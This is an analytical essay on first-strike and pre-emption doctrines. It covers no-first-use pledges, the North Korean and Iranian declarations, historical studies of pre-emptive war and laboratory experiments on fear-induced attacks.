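RAND expected that the doctrine, and attacks made under it, would tend to intimidate weaker rivals but have the opposite effect on stronger ones, which would be better able to build weapons that an American attack could not easily reach. RAND contrasted Libya, which gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical programmes after the invasion of Iraq, with Iran, which was less inclined to do so. Libya is weak evidence for intimidation because, as RAND acknowledged, the country had been moving towards compliance for years.

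RAND concluded that a state that thought an American attack was inevitable might see striking first as its only way to make up for its military weakness. Chinese military writings already discussed striking American forces first in a confrontation over Taiwan. American statements about the merits of preventive attack could strengthen the belief that war was coming, but actual attacks would probably strengthen it more. Even if Washington dropped the doctrine, potential targets could not ignore the threat from its forces. RAND reached these judgements by reasoning, since the study's detailed cases are about states deciding whether to attack, and none covers how a rival responded to a declaration.

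### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

Researchers know more about the opposite kind of declaration, the no-first-use pledge, in which a state promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. The pledge rules out a nuclear pre-emptive strike but not a conventional one. If rivals believed such pledges, that would be good evidence that words alone can change how likely they think an attack is.

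Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, examined how adversaries responded to pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India not to use nuclear weapons first. They started from the theory of costly signals, which holds that a statement is persuasive only if a state with hostile intentions would be unwilling to make it. Such a state gives up very little by making a pledge alone. They found that adversaries believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly benign, or if the pledging state has no military ability to use nuclear weapons first against them. These conditions are rare. If relations are hostile and the state has even a latent ability to do so, adversaries assume that first use remains possible.

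The finding implies that a pledge has little effect. In the abstract of an earlier draft, which the University of Oslo published for a seminar, the researchers wrote that a pledge is "almost by definition unnecessary" where adversaries do believe it. Three countries are a small sample, but the Chinese case shows how hard it is to persuade a suspicious rival.

China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, and has repeated the pledge since. It backed the pledge for decades by keeping its warheads in central stores, away from the missiles, so that preparing a strike took time. Mount calls this a costly signal, because it also left the arsenal more vulnerable to attack. American officials were still unconvinced, and Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2020 that he "could drive a truck through" the pledge. American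 experts doubt that China would keep it if it expected a conventional attack on its nuclear forces or their command systems, or the occupation of territory it claims.

Mount concludes that China's no-first-use pledge does not affect American planning for wars over Taiwan, Korea or the South China Sea. He expects that an American pledge would change China's plans just as little, especially if American forces stayed as they were. He would rather see Washington reduce its reliance on nuclear first use, even if it never announces the change.

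Announcing restraint evidently does not determine what a country's generals plan or what its government buys, and there is little reason to think that announcing a right to strike first does. Chinese experts have long argued that their country's no-first-use pledge went together with a small arsenal, and Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general, wrote in 2018 that China would have to expand its forces greatly to abandon it. Since 2020 China has expanded them dramatically while keeping the pledge. The Soviet Union declared a no-first-use policy in 1982, but Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* reports that its military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine.

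Pledges also seem to have set few precedents. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, found no historical evidence that a change in American policy would directly affect whether other states sought nuclear weapons.

### Whether a threat is easier to believe than a promise

Even if rivals dismiss promises of restraint, they should learn more from a threat to strike first. Suppose that every government with no plan to strike first would make a no-first-use pledge, and that 90 per cent of those with such a plan would also make it, hoping their rival would relax. A rival that put the chance of attack at 10 per cent would then lower its estimate only to about 9 per cent on hearing the pledge. A threat to strike first brings condemnation and gives the rival time to hide or disperse its forces, so a government that does not mean it has less reason to make one.

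The difference is smaller than it looks, because bluffing is most useful to a government that wants to deter an attack but does not want to fight. The findings on pledges also imply that a threat has limited effect. A rival learns little from a threat if hostile relations and a visible capability already lead it to expect first use, and it may not take the threat seriously if relations are friendly or the capability is missing.

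Governments may act on threats more readily than on promises, because a government that wrongly ignores a threat could lose its missiles, while one that wrongly ignores a promise only overspends on guarding them. Lawfare describes great powers that plan for the worst case and so assume an adversary would use nuclear weapons sooner than they would themselves. A state that plans this way is not necessarily closer to attacking, since it may only disperse its missiles or build more shelters.

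India and Pakistan offer a rough comparison. India's official doctrine of January 2003 pledges no first use of nuclear weapons, except in response to a biological or chemical attack on its forces (CNDP India, *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons*). Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, later devoted a book chapter to the reasons for the pledge. Vipin Narang, who also worked on the study of pledges, argued that India might still launch a nuclear first strike if it believed Pakistan was about to use battlefield nuclear weapons. South Asian Voices cites evidence that contradicts his argument.

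Some Pakistani supporters of the country's nuclear arsenal took reports of Menon's remarks as proof of their worst suspicions, according to the Stimson Center. A few passages in a retired official's book seem to have influenced them more than a long-standing formal pledge. But they already held those suspicions, and the organisation that runs Pakistan's arsenal was already improving its ability to strike Indian nuclear forces. The remarks may have strengthened the case for a programme that Pakistan would have pursued anyway.

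### Public messages that inflame or calm

A public message can change behaviour even if neither side learns anything new about the other's weapons. With the values in the earlier table, a state waits if it is sure its rival will wait and strikes if it is sure its rival will strike, so either expectation is self-fulfilling when both states hold it. A message that led both governments to expect a strike when they had previously expected peace could therefore start a war.

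Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), studied who can use messages in this way. In their model, two players each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing everything about the other. A third party, called the extremist, wants to influence the outcome and can make a public statement that carries no direct penalty and commits nobody. The extremist may be a hawk who wants aggression or a dove who wants restraint.

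The result depends on whether the players match the aggression they expect or yield to it. If they match it, a hawkish extremist can make both of them more aggressive and leave both worse off, but a dovish one cannot calm them. If they yield to it, as in the game of chicken, a hawkish extremist cannot manipulate them, but a dovish one can persuade one player to back down, which makes the other bolder.

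Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* illustrates the hawkish case with the November 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai, which raised tensions while Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service seemed to inflame the conflict deliberately. The attack was far more than a statement, but it also worked as a public signal that could make each government expect hostility from the other.

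The model does not exactly fit a declared doctrine, because one of the two opponents makes the declaration and may suffer consequences for it. It better fits the talk around official policy, such as a general's interview or a politician's call for war. Such remarks don't commit the government to anything, but they could do harm if each side expects the other to react to them. By the same logic, softening a doctrine in this kind of rivalry might not calm anyone while the government's own hawks kept talking.

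### When the words should matter

A declaration should matter most to an undecided rival. Suppose three governments would each strike if they put the chance of being attacked above 50 per cent, and they currently put it at 1, 10 and 60 per cent. All three hear the announcement from the earlier example and then see missile launchers leaving their bases. The first government's estimate rises to only about 11 per cent, so it waits. The third was ready to strike before the announcement. Only the second strikes because of the announcement, since seeing the launchers alone would not have raised its estimate above 50 per cent.

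A declaration is also more informative when a weapon's purpose is unclear. A state that buys accurate long-range missiles may want them for retaliation or for a first strike, and its doctrine may be the best clue a rival has. The United States had less to reveal about its power in 2002, but it could still reveal how readily it would use that power.

A declaration can restrain a rival only if it identifies an act the rival can safely give up. A threat to attack missiles as crews fuel them may meet this condition, but a threat to attack any hostile state that seeks powerful weapons probably does not, because that state may think those weapons are its only protection.

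For a threat to work, the rival must also have some way to yield. A government may give up a disputed island when threatened, but one that expects to be overthrown has little left to lose. RAND thought threats of retaliation were unlikely to stop such a government from striking first. It advised the United States to make its bases, forces and satellites harder to disable, so that a frightened enemy would gain less by attacking them.

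## North Korea and Iran: first-strike rules adopted under threat

North Korea and Iran each spent years facing an enemy that threatened to strike first, and each then announced that it might do the same. North Korea wrote this into law in September 2022. Iran's Defence Council made a similar statement in January 2026, less than eight weeks before Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The order of events suggests that one state's first-strike doctrine can lead its rival to adopt one too. But both governments had other reasons for their announcements, and Iran had recently been through a war.

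### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it plans to counter the North's with conventional missiles. Under a plan called Kill Chain, if it saw signs of an attack, it would destroy North Korean weapons before the North could fire them. It would use missile defences to try to stop any missiles the North still managed to launch. Under another plan, Korean Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR), it would kill the North's leaders, including Kim Jong Un. Seoul calls the combination the three-axis system.

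Kill Chain is openly pre-emptive, while officials have mostly described KMPR as retaliation for a nuclear attack. Panda (2022), in *South Korea's "Decapitation" Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits*, shows how easily KMPR could become pre-emptive too. When the government first disclosed KMPR to lawmakers, after the North's fifth nuclear test in September 2016, an anonymous military source told reporters that the South would level the parts of Pyongyang where leaders might be hiding "as soon as the North shows any signs of using a nuclear weapon".

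President Moon Jae-in, who was trying to negotiate with Kim, renamed the plan "Overwhelming Response" but did not abandon it. After taking office in May 2022, his successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, restored the old name and gave both plans new prominence.

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons a counterforce attack. Ian Bowers and Henrik Stålhane Hiim studied South Korea's non-nuclear counterforce strategy in the journal *International Security* in 2021, and saw it partly as a hedge against abandonment by the United States. It makes little difference to Kim Jong Un whether a conventional or a nuclear missile destroys his launchers. If he expects to lose them by waiting, he becomes more willing to strike first.

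### The laws of 2013 and 2022

North Korea's law of April 2013 allowed its supreme commander to order the use of nuclear weapons to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state. The law of September 2022 sets out when he might use them earlier. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) describes one condition that permits a pre-emptive nuclear strike if a deadly attack on major strategic targets appears to be "on the horizon". Another permits nuclear use for "taking the initiative in war", which could cover a war that had begun with conventional weapons.

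The new law also deals with an attack on Kim himself. If hostile forces endanger his command over the arsenal, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. North Korea had not said this before.

Observers disagree about how much changed. Davenport holds that the main principles of the North's strategy had stayed the same since 2013. APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, a commentary by the nuclear command specialist Salma Shaheen, argues that the new law dropped Pyongyang's earlier caveats on first use. Both can be right, because the North had long meant to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a war at home, and in 2022 it announced that it might also use them before a war began.

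The automatic strike is meant to deter any plan to kill Kim. Such a plan is attractive mainly because his death might prevent a launch, and under the law it would not. In the earlier table, a state that loses 40 by attacking a peaceful rival, 100 by being struck while it waits and 70 if both sides strike has a strike threshold of 57 per cent. If those were South Korea's losses, and an automatic launch raised the 70 to 90 because killing Kim no longer limited the damage, the South's threshold would rise to 80 per cent. It would rise further if the South also stood to lose more by attacking a peaceful North, for example because the attack set off a nuclear launch.

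This warning has to be public to work, so North Korea had a good reason to publish it that was unrelated to imitation. The warning makes a first strike less useful to the South, but the clause on pre-emption in the same law makes the South more afraid of waiting, because it gives Seoul more reason to think that the North will strike early in a crisis.

The automatic clause also creates a risk of mistaken launch. In a war, the South would fire at many underground sites, and Panda points out that a missile might land near Kim by chance. Kim, who had heard for years that Seoul meant to kill him, could take the explosion for an assassination attempt. Shaheen adds that the North has limited ability to detect and assess a small cruise missile attack. Because the North has promised to respond immediately, it would have little time to discover a mistake.

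Kim might also let officers in the field decide when to fire, so that they could still do so if he died. President Eisenhower gave American units similar authority in the 1950s. Panda saw hints of delegation at a North Korean military meeting in June 2022, but Shaheen doubts that a ruler who has shared so little power would do it.

### How much Kill Chain explains

Kim clearly had the South's plans in mind. In late July 2022, about six weeks before the new law, he said Seoul was "grossly mistaken" if it thought it could destroy his nuclear forces pre-emptively, as Kill Chain is meant to do. He also threatened Yoon by name for the first time and warned that an attempt at pre-emption would lead to the annihilation of Yoon's government and army.

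His speech and the wording of the automatic clause make it very likely that South Korean plans shaped the law. They are weaker evidence about the clause on pre-emption, because the North's arsenal had also changed. Between 2017 and 2020 North Korea passed several technical milestones and began to mass-produce warheads and launchers. In 2021 Kim announced that he would develop tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. With more warheads, a government no longer has to save them all for the last resort and can plan to use some at the start of a war. In April 2022, before Yoon took office, Kim said that his nuclear forces should repel an attack as well as deter one. Davenport notes that the North's missile tests had suggested this wider role even earlier.

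Kim also had diplomatic motives for the law, which would have made it useful to him even if Kill Chain had never existed. In his speech presenting the law, he called North Korea's nuclear status "irreversible" and ruled out giving up the weapons in any future talks. Shaheen reads the law partly as a bid for status, since other nuclear powers publish their doctrines and the North included a promise not to share its weapons.

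The years under Moon offer a rough test of whether South Korea's words mattered separately from its missiles. Seoul softened its language, including the name of its plan to kill Kim, and the North continued to build weapons. But the South also kept its missiles, so the milder name gave Kim no reason to feel safe.

South Korea has never carried out a Kill Chain strike, so the North was reacting to threats and weapons, not to an attack. The North has not struck pre-emptively either. It tested about 95 missiles in 2022 and has been introducing solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch at short notice. Solid-fuel missiles make a quick strike easier, but they would also help a state that only wanted its missiles to survive an attack. Davenport thinks the law will not restrain Kim, because a largely symbolic parliament passed it and he can have it changed.

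Panda wants South Korea to stop threatening Kim's life. He suggests that it use the same sensors and missiles against launchers in wartime, and protect itself with shelters, concealment and missile defence. This would remove the threat to Kim, but not the threat to the North's launchers.

### Iran after the war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day war by bombing three nuclear sites. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Israel hit missile sites and dozens of commanders in Iran's missile force, which made it hard for Iran to hit back quickly. Iran still fired about 500 missiles at Israel. Afterwards the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered the creation of a Defence Council.

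On 6 January 2026 the council announced that Iran, acting in legitimate self-defence, did not consider itself limited to reacting after an attack and would take "objective signs of threat" into account (the translation The Jerusalem Post used). Iran International's *Iran warns it may act before an attack* (2026) also quotes a warning that threatening language and interference could count as hostile behaviour if they went "beyond verbal posturing".

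The council did not define what counts as an objective sign. The Strategist's *Iran is rewriting its rules of war* (2026) suggests that the phrase could cover intelligence reports, troop movements, cyber activity or even a speech. An enemy that wanted to avoid an Iranian strike could not tell what it should stop doing. The article also suggests that the announcement may reflect weakness, because Israel had shown that Iran's airspace was exposed, and a government confident of its defences has less need to announce when it might attack.

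The timing suggests a more immediate cause than the June war. Protests had spread across Iran for nine days, and a rights group had counted at least 29 deaths and more than 1,200 arrests. Two days before the council spoke, and one day after US airstrikes in Venezuela, President Trump had warned of a strong American response if the authorities resumed killing protesters. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, wrote on 7 January that American and Israeli threats could make a "preemptive war" against Israel an option.

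Other officials soon took up the theme. JURIST's *Iran warns US against military action in aftermath of Venezuela operation* (2026) quotes the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, who repeated the phrase about objective signs and named American bases and ships as targets if the United States attacked. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was prepared for war and also ready to negotiate. Vatanka's *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that by 20 February the chief of staff of the armed forces had announced a shift to an "offensive doctrine", which some establishment figures thought was reckless.

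### The attack of February 2026

If Iran intended to follow its January statement, it had reason to do so in February, when American forces were gathering in the Gulf and Iranian officials expected them to attack Iran's missiles in a short, intense campaign. But Iran kept negotiating. It met American negotiators for a third round of talks on 26 February and had more technical talks planned for the following week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

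Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February. They had delayed the operation by a week, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), and designed the opening strike to hit Khamenei, his sons and several meetings of senior officials. Khamenei was among the dead. In January Iran had claimed the right to strike first, but it did not do so when it saw an attack being prepared, so the statement had not yet changed what Iran did. Its leaders may have hoped for a deal, or judged that firing missiles would enlarge the attack rather than prevent it.

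The attackers also claimed to be preventing an attack. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said he expected missiles and drones to hit Israel "in the immediate future", Jewish Journal's *Israel, US strike Iran* (2026) reported. American officials told reporters they had seen indications that Iran might strike US forces, "perhaps preemptively". The next day, other officials acknowledged to congressional staff that no intelligence suggested Iran had planned to attack first, according to Stewart and Pamuk's *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US*. Reuters reported that Iran called the attack unprovoked and pointed out that it had come during negotiations.

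The Defence Council's statement had made the American claim easier to believe, whether or not anyone in Washington had it in mind. A government that says it may strike before it is attacked gives its enemies a ready explanation for attacking it. In this case, questions from Congress discredited the explanation within a day.

An official quoted by RFE/RL gave a reason that fits the theory of first-strike advantage more closely. He said that destroying Iran's missiles before launch would result in far fewer American casualties than waiting for Iran to use them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran had already told its field commanders how to respond if anyone attacked. "It was automatic," he said, according to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026).

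North Korea announced an automatic response to discourage an attack on its leader, but Rubio cited an automatic response by Iran as a reason to attack sooner. The effect depends on what the attacker expects to destroy. A guaranteed response deters a rival that cannot prevent it, but it may tempt a rival that believes it can destroy most of the missiles first to attack, particularly if it thinks war is coming anyway.

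Rubio's account does not reliably explain why the United States went to war. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) quotes him saying on the same occasion that "this had to happen no matter what". Israeli officials told Axios that their government would probably not have attacked without Trump's approval. Naysan Rafati, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Fortune (2026) that opportunity seemed to matter at least as much as any threat.

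### The July fighting

Iran retaliated against targets far beyond Israel, including American bases, Gulf cities and Amazon data centres. A ceasefire followed in April but did not hold completely. In June the Revolutionary Guard, which controls Iran's missiles, said it had fired 12 ballistic missiles at an air base in Jordan in response to American strikes near Tehran, according to TRT World's *Iran says it struck US air base in Jordan* (2026). Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad later that month.

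The memorandum collapsed in early July. Chatham House's *Iran’s calculus* (2026) says that Iran, believing Washington had broken the agreement, attacked commercial ships in the Omani part of the Strait of Hormuz, and that the United States then intervened. American aircraft struck Iran on 13 consecutive nights. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July to give diplomacy another chance, and on 26 July Iran said it would hold its fire as long as the United States did, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy.

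Two days later, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Muwaffaq Salti, an air base in Jordan that American forces use. US Central Command called it "an attempted surprise attack". Finley (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*, that defenders intercepted all the missiles. On 30 July the United States answered with what it called a "heavy wave" of airstrikes on command centres and missile sites. Iran said the strikes also hit a residential building and killed two children, according to Michigan Public (2026).

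Iran later used the missile attack of 28 July as its main example of pre-emption. On 26 August the army's spokesman, Brigadier General Mohammad Akraminia, said Iran's doctrine had moved from defence to offence and now included pre-emptive strikes. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he cited the attack in Jordan and said American forces had been assembling people and equipment at the base to intensify their attacks on Iran. The state broadcaster, Press TV, reported the change in *Iran could take ‘pre-emptive’ action under new ‘offensive’ doctrine* (2026).

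His account could be true, since there had been reports before Trump's pause that Washington was about to escalate sharply, and an army can use a pause to prepare. But Iran described the attack differently at the time. The Revolutionary Guard demanded an end to American "threats" and "illegal interventions against our interests", as The New Region reported, and did not claim to have stopped an attack. Days earlier, the Institute for the Study of War (2026) had observed that Iran was presenting its operations as retaliation even when they served its own aims.

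The small size of the attack also counts against Akraminia's version. Jordan's army said it intercepted five missiles. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, counted 166 ballistic missiles that Iran and its allies had fired at Jordan between February and the April ceasefire. A handful of missiles could embarrass Trump or serve as a warning, but could hardly have stopped a large air force from attacking.

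Even the date of the example is disputed. Azizi, an analyst of Iranian security policy, understood Akraminia to mean an attack on 17 July. That attack killed American service members, but it followed seven nights of American strikes (The Aviationist, 2026), so it could not have been an attempt to strike first.

Other observers explain the 28 July attack without mentioning fear. FDD called it "preemptive rather than retaliatory", yet argued that Iran's leaders had grown bolder because they thought oil prices, the coming midterm elections and munitions shortages would restrain Trump. On that account, Iran attacked because it saw an opportunity. *The Iranian Arena* (2026), by the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, links the attack to the deaths of Revolutionary Guard advisers in joint American and Saudi strikes in Iraq. That would make it revenge, but the group dates those strikes to 29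 July, a day after the attack, so either the date or the explanation is wrong.

Iran has carried out at most one pre-emptive strike. It came months into a war and was the first shot after a four-day pause.

### What changed in Iran

Iran's approach to retaliation has changed more clearly than its approach to pre-emption. In June 2025 Iran struggled to respond quickly. Akraminia said that in February 2026 it responded within two hours. The scale of its attacks on neighbouring states leaves no doubt that it also widened the war. Some of the talk about an offensive doctrine refers only to this faster, wider retaliation. Hossein Mohebi, a Revolutionary Guard spokesman, said that if a country attacked Iran, "we will both respond and launch an offensive". Outlook India's *Iran Offensive Doctrine* points out that those words do not commit Iran to attacking first.

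Iranian officials have not settled on one version of the doctrine. The chief of the general staff, Ali Abdollahi, wrote on X that Iran's forces would not wait for the enemy to move once Iran had confirmed signs of hostile action, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Иран не намерен ждать нападения противника для нанесения ответного удара*. On 9 November 2026, Akraminia described the armed forces as still in transition, as state-run Press TV reported in *Iran to pursue ‘offensive’ military doctrine, geographically unrestricted response to aggression* (2026). He spoke mainly about answering aggression quickly and without geographical limits. Chatham House thought it too early to speak of a new doctrine.

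Akraminia also said that if an enemy did not attack, this might mean that Iran had deterred it or that it had troubles at home, and did not show that the threat had diminished, according to Tehran Times' *Iran shifts towards offensive military doctrine, with no geographical limits on response*. In effect, he treated restraint as equally likely whether or not the threat had diminished. A government that reasons this way learns nothing from a rival's restraint, so its estimate of the danger can only stay the same or rise.

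### Why Iran changed its language

Attacks on Iran best explain the underlying shift. Akraminia dated it to the aftermath of the June war. Azizi reasons that retaliating after an attack had failed to prevent repeated American and Israeli strikes, so Iran began trying to deter its enemies while they were still preparing. The killing of Khamenei can only have strengthened the argument. Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council after the July fighting, has gone further and asked why any country should forgo nuclear weapons if obeying international rules does not protect it.

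Trump's warning helps to explain the timing of the Defence Council's statement, which came two days after it and more than six months after the June war. The council also said that threatening language could itself count as hostile. But Trump had made a specific threat during a crisis, and a general doctrine of striking first might have had less effect on the council.

The council was also addressing Iranians. Officials were blaming the protests on Israel and the United States, and a warning to foreign enemies supported that story. Vatanka found that Iran's leaders saw the confrontation as a matter of survival and feared that their enemies would combine airstrikes with an uprising. Because the two threats were linked in this way, it is hard to say whether a given statement was meant to prevent a foreign attack or a domestic revolt.

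Bargaining explains more of what Iran said from August onwards. On 16 August, unnamed Iranian officials told the *Wall Street Journal* about plans for pre-emptive strikes. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that they disclosed the plans deliberately, to press Washington into concessions and restore deterrence. Chatham House describes an increasingly influential group in Tehran that similarly wants to frighten the United States before negotiating with it. In early September, Iran test-fired a missile over an American warship, and Rezaei said the launch was meant to show that Iran would no longer tolerate the US naval blockade.

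An enemy cannot safely assume that all this is bluff, since some of the same officials control the missiles.

### States that did not copy

Two cases cannot show how often one state's first-strike doctrine provokes another, especially when the second state announced one in both cases. Suppose that 20 states had faced such a doctrine and only North Korea and Iran, or 10 per cent, had responded in kind. If 10 per cent of states that had never faced one also claimed a right to strike first, facing one would have made no difference. Making this comparison would require counting the states that announced no first-strike doctrine, which are easy to overlook. States also tend to aim these doctrines at enemies they already fear, so a bad relationship may produce both declarations.

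The United Arab Emirates did not answer Iran's claim of a right to act on signs of a threat with a similar claim, at least in the first days of the war. By then, Iran had attacked it with more than 1,400 missiles and drones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), issued on 8 March, declared that the country was in "a state of defense" and did not seek escalation. It reserved the right to take all necessary measures but claimed no right to strike before an attack. The Emirates are much smaller than Iran and have a powerful ally in the United States, so they had less to gain from threatening to strike first.

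Iran's own past is a more useful comparison. Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, and the United States announced in 2002 that it might attack hostile states before they became dangerous. Iran had good reason to think that both policies applied to it. Individual commanders sometimes threatened to strike first in the years that followed, but Azizi notes that Iranian officials traditionally avoided formalising even "forward defence", their long-standing practice of confronting enemies beyond Iran's borders. Iran went more than two decades without formally adopting a doctrine to match those of its enemies, and began to do so only after Israel and the United States had bombed it.

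## How often fear of attack leads to a first strike

States have rarely started a war mainly because they expected an attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 and judged only three to be pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Laboratory experiments suggest that fear leads to attacks more often. In some, at least half the players attack an opponent who would gain nothing by attacking them.

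### Three wars in 67

Reiter called a war pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected an enemy attack in the near future. The attackers had other motives even in the three cases he counted as pre-emptive. In 1914 Germany wanted to fight Russia before Russia grew stronger, and in 1950 China wanted to save North Korea's communist government as well as keep American troops away from its own border.

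Each of the three attackers was reacting to armies that were already massing or on the move, and none was responding chiefly to a declared doctrine. In the Korean case, the attacker also gave a warning. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told India's ambassador in October 1950 that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea, but Washington did not believe him.

Reiter thought that there are so few cases because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor, and may lose allies and support at home even if the strike succeeds. Israel's decision not to strike first in October 1973 fits this explanation. With the values in the earlier cost table, condemnation that added 30 to the cost of attacking a peaceful rival would raise the strike threshold from 57 to 70 per cent. If Reiter is right, a declared doctrine could do harm by making first strikes more respectable. RAND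 had this worry about the American strategy of 2002.

But his definition is narrow. It excludes wars in which fear was the second most important cause, even though Fearon argued that first-strike advantages mostly work by aggravating other causes. Counting how wars begin also leaves out most first strikes made during wars, such as Iran's disputed missile attack on the base in Jordan.

A broader definition that includes preventive wars gives a much higher figure. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. He relied on databases that label some states revisionist, meaning they want to change the existing order. He assumed that a state content with that order would almost never attack a revisionist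 one except to forestall a threat.

The databases do not record how imminent the threat was, so Lindley could not separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones. Most of the wars he adds to Reiter's three may be preventive, in which case the two counts do not conflict. Lindley's method also misses any revisionist state that attacked out of fear.

Lindley found that the states that started these wars had, in aggregate, less than half the power of their targets, which he took as a sign of desperation. This imbalance fits preventive war better than pre-emptive war. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, a much weaker state gains little by striking first. However, a weak state that expects to lose more power has a reason to fight early, which is the motive for preventive war. In related work, Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut found that states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the 1800s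 but only 33 per cent after 1945. Those figures are not limited to states that feared an attack, but they suggest that leaders often overestimate what they will gain by starting a war.

### Near misses

A list of wars leaves out the occasions when a government almost struck, such as Israel's debate in October 1973 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recount how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant-colonel, saw five American missiles on his early-warning system. He decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on. He later said he had based the decision on a guess.

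A Soviet launch that night would have been mistaken retaliation rather than pre-emption, but it too would have meant acting on weak evidence for fear of waiting too long. Historians cannot just add such episodes to Reiter's three wars, because Petrov's decision to wait despite an alarming report is also evidence of restraint. The episode does show that there could have been more pre-emptive wars if a few people had decided differently.

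### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are easier to identify, because the target makes the purpose fairly clear. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Their data don't include plans that remained secret.

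They found that three conditions made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely:

- the two states had fought each other before;
- the state seeking the weapons was highly autocratic;
- the two states had opposed foreign-policy interests.

The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues later reran the original code on the original data and got the same result. Their check confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases.

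Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the idea that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters these attacks. States were willing to risk substantial retaliation or condemnation when they thought a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat. This fits poorly with Reiter's explanation, but an air raid on a reactor usually does the attacker less harm than a war. Some of the attacks also came during wars that had already begun, such as the American bombing of Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, when hitting one more target did little to change how other states saw the attacker. And with so few attacks to study, failing to detect a deterrent effect is weak evidence that there is none.

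The finding about past conflict suggests that attacks are most likely between states that already have strong reasons to fear each other. These states would learn the least from a new declaration of hostile intent.

### Games in which attacking brings no gain

In real wars, fear is usually mixed with ambition. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game that removes ambition as a motive. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either may press a button. Pressing it costs the player 100 yen and the opponent 1,000. Only the first press counts, so the slower player cannot hit back. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

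About half of the 32 players in this version pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and just 1 of 26 pressed it. This is strong evidence that most attackers in the first version acted out of fear, not spite, although some players may also have felt it was wrong to attack an opponent who could not attack them.

Even a modest fear of attack makes pressing sensible in this game. If both players press, each has roughly an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose 550 yen. The strike threshold is therefore 100/(100 + 1,000 − 550), or about 18 per cent. About half the players did press, so anyone who predicted this correctly would have done better to press too. The players' fear of attack was self-fulfilling, as Schelling had described.

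The same three researchers repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Each player had 1,000 yen and lost 500 if the opponent pressed first, which raised the threshold to 33 per cent. Only 19 per cent pressed, too few to make pressing worthwhile.

On a seven-point scale, students who pressed rated their earlier concern that the opponent would press first at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Half of those who pressed said they would have been more satisfied if nobody had. They answered after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had done. The researchers had also divided the students into two groups by their taste in paintings. Exactly the same share attacked members of their own group as members of the other, so the group label alone was not enough to make an opponent frightening.

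Governments decide in groups, which might make them calmer or more suspicious than individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, had 399 students play either alone or in teams of three, with five minutes to decide. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked another individual, and teams attacked other teams at almost the same rate, even after discussion.

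Teams that faced a single person attacked most often, at roughly double the rate of the other groups, although the researchers had expected players to fear teams most. These teams may have felt more exposed because their members had 1,200 yen to lose between them, while their opponent had only 400. Or, like Schelling's burglar, they may have attacked because they expected a frightened opponent to strike.

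Expected losses do not explain all the differences between these experiments. The strike threshold in the study of teams was 40 per cent, higher than at Hokkaido, yet individuals in that study attacked about twice as often. The share of their money that students stood to lose may have mattered more than the amount in yen. It was four-fifths in the study of teams and half at Hokkaido.

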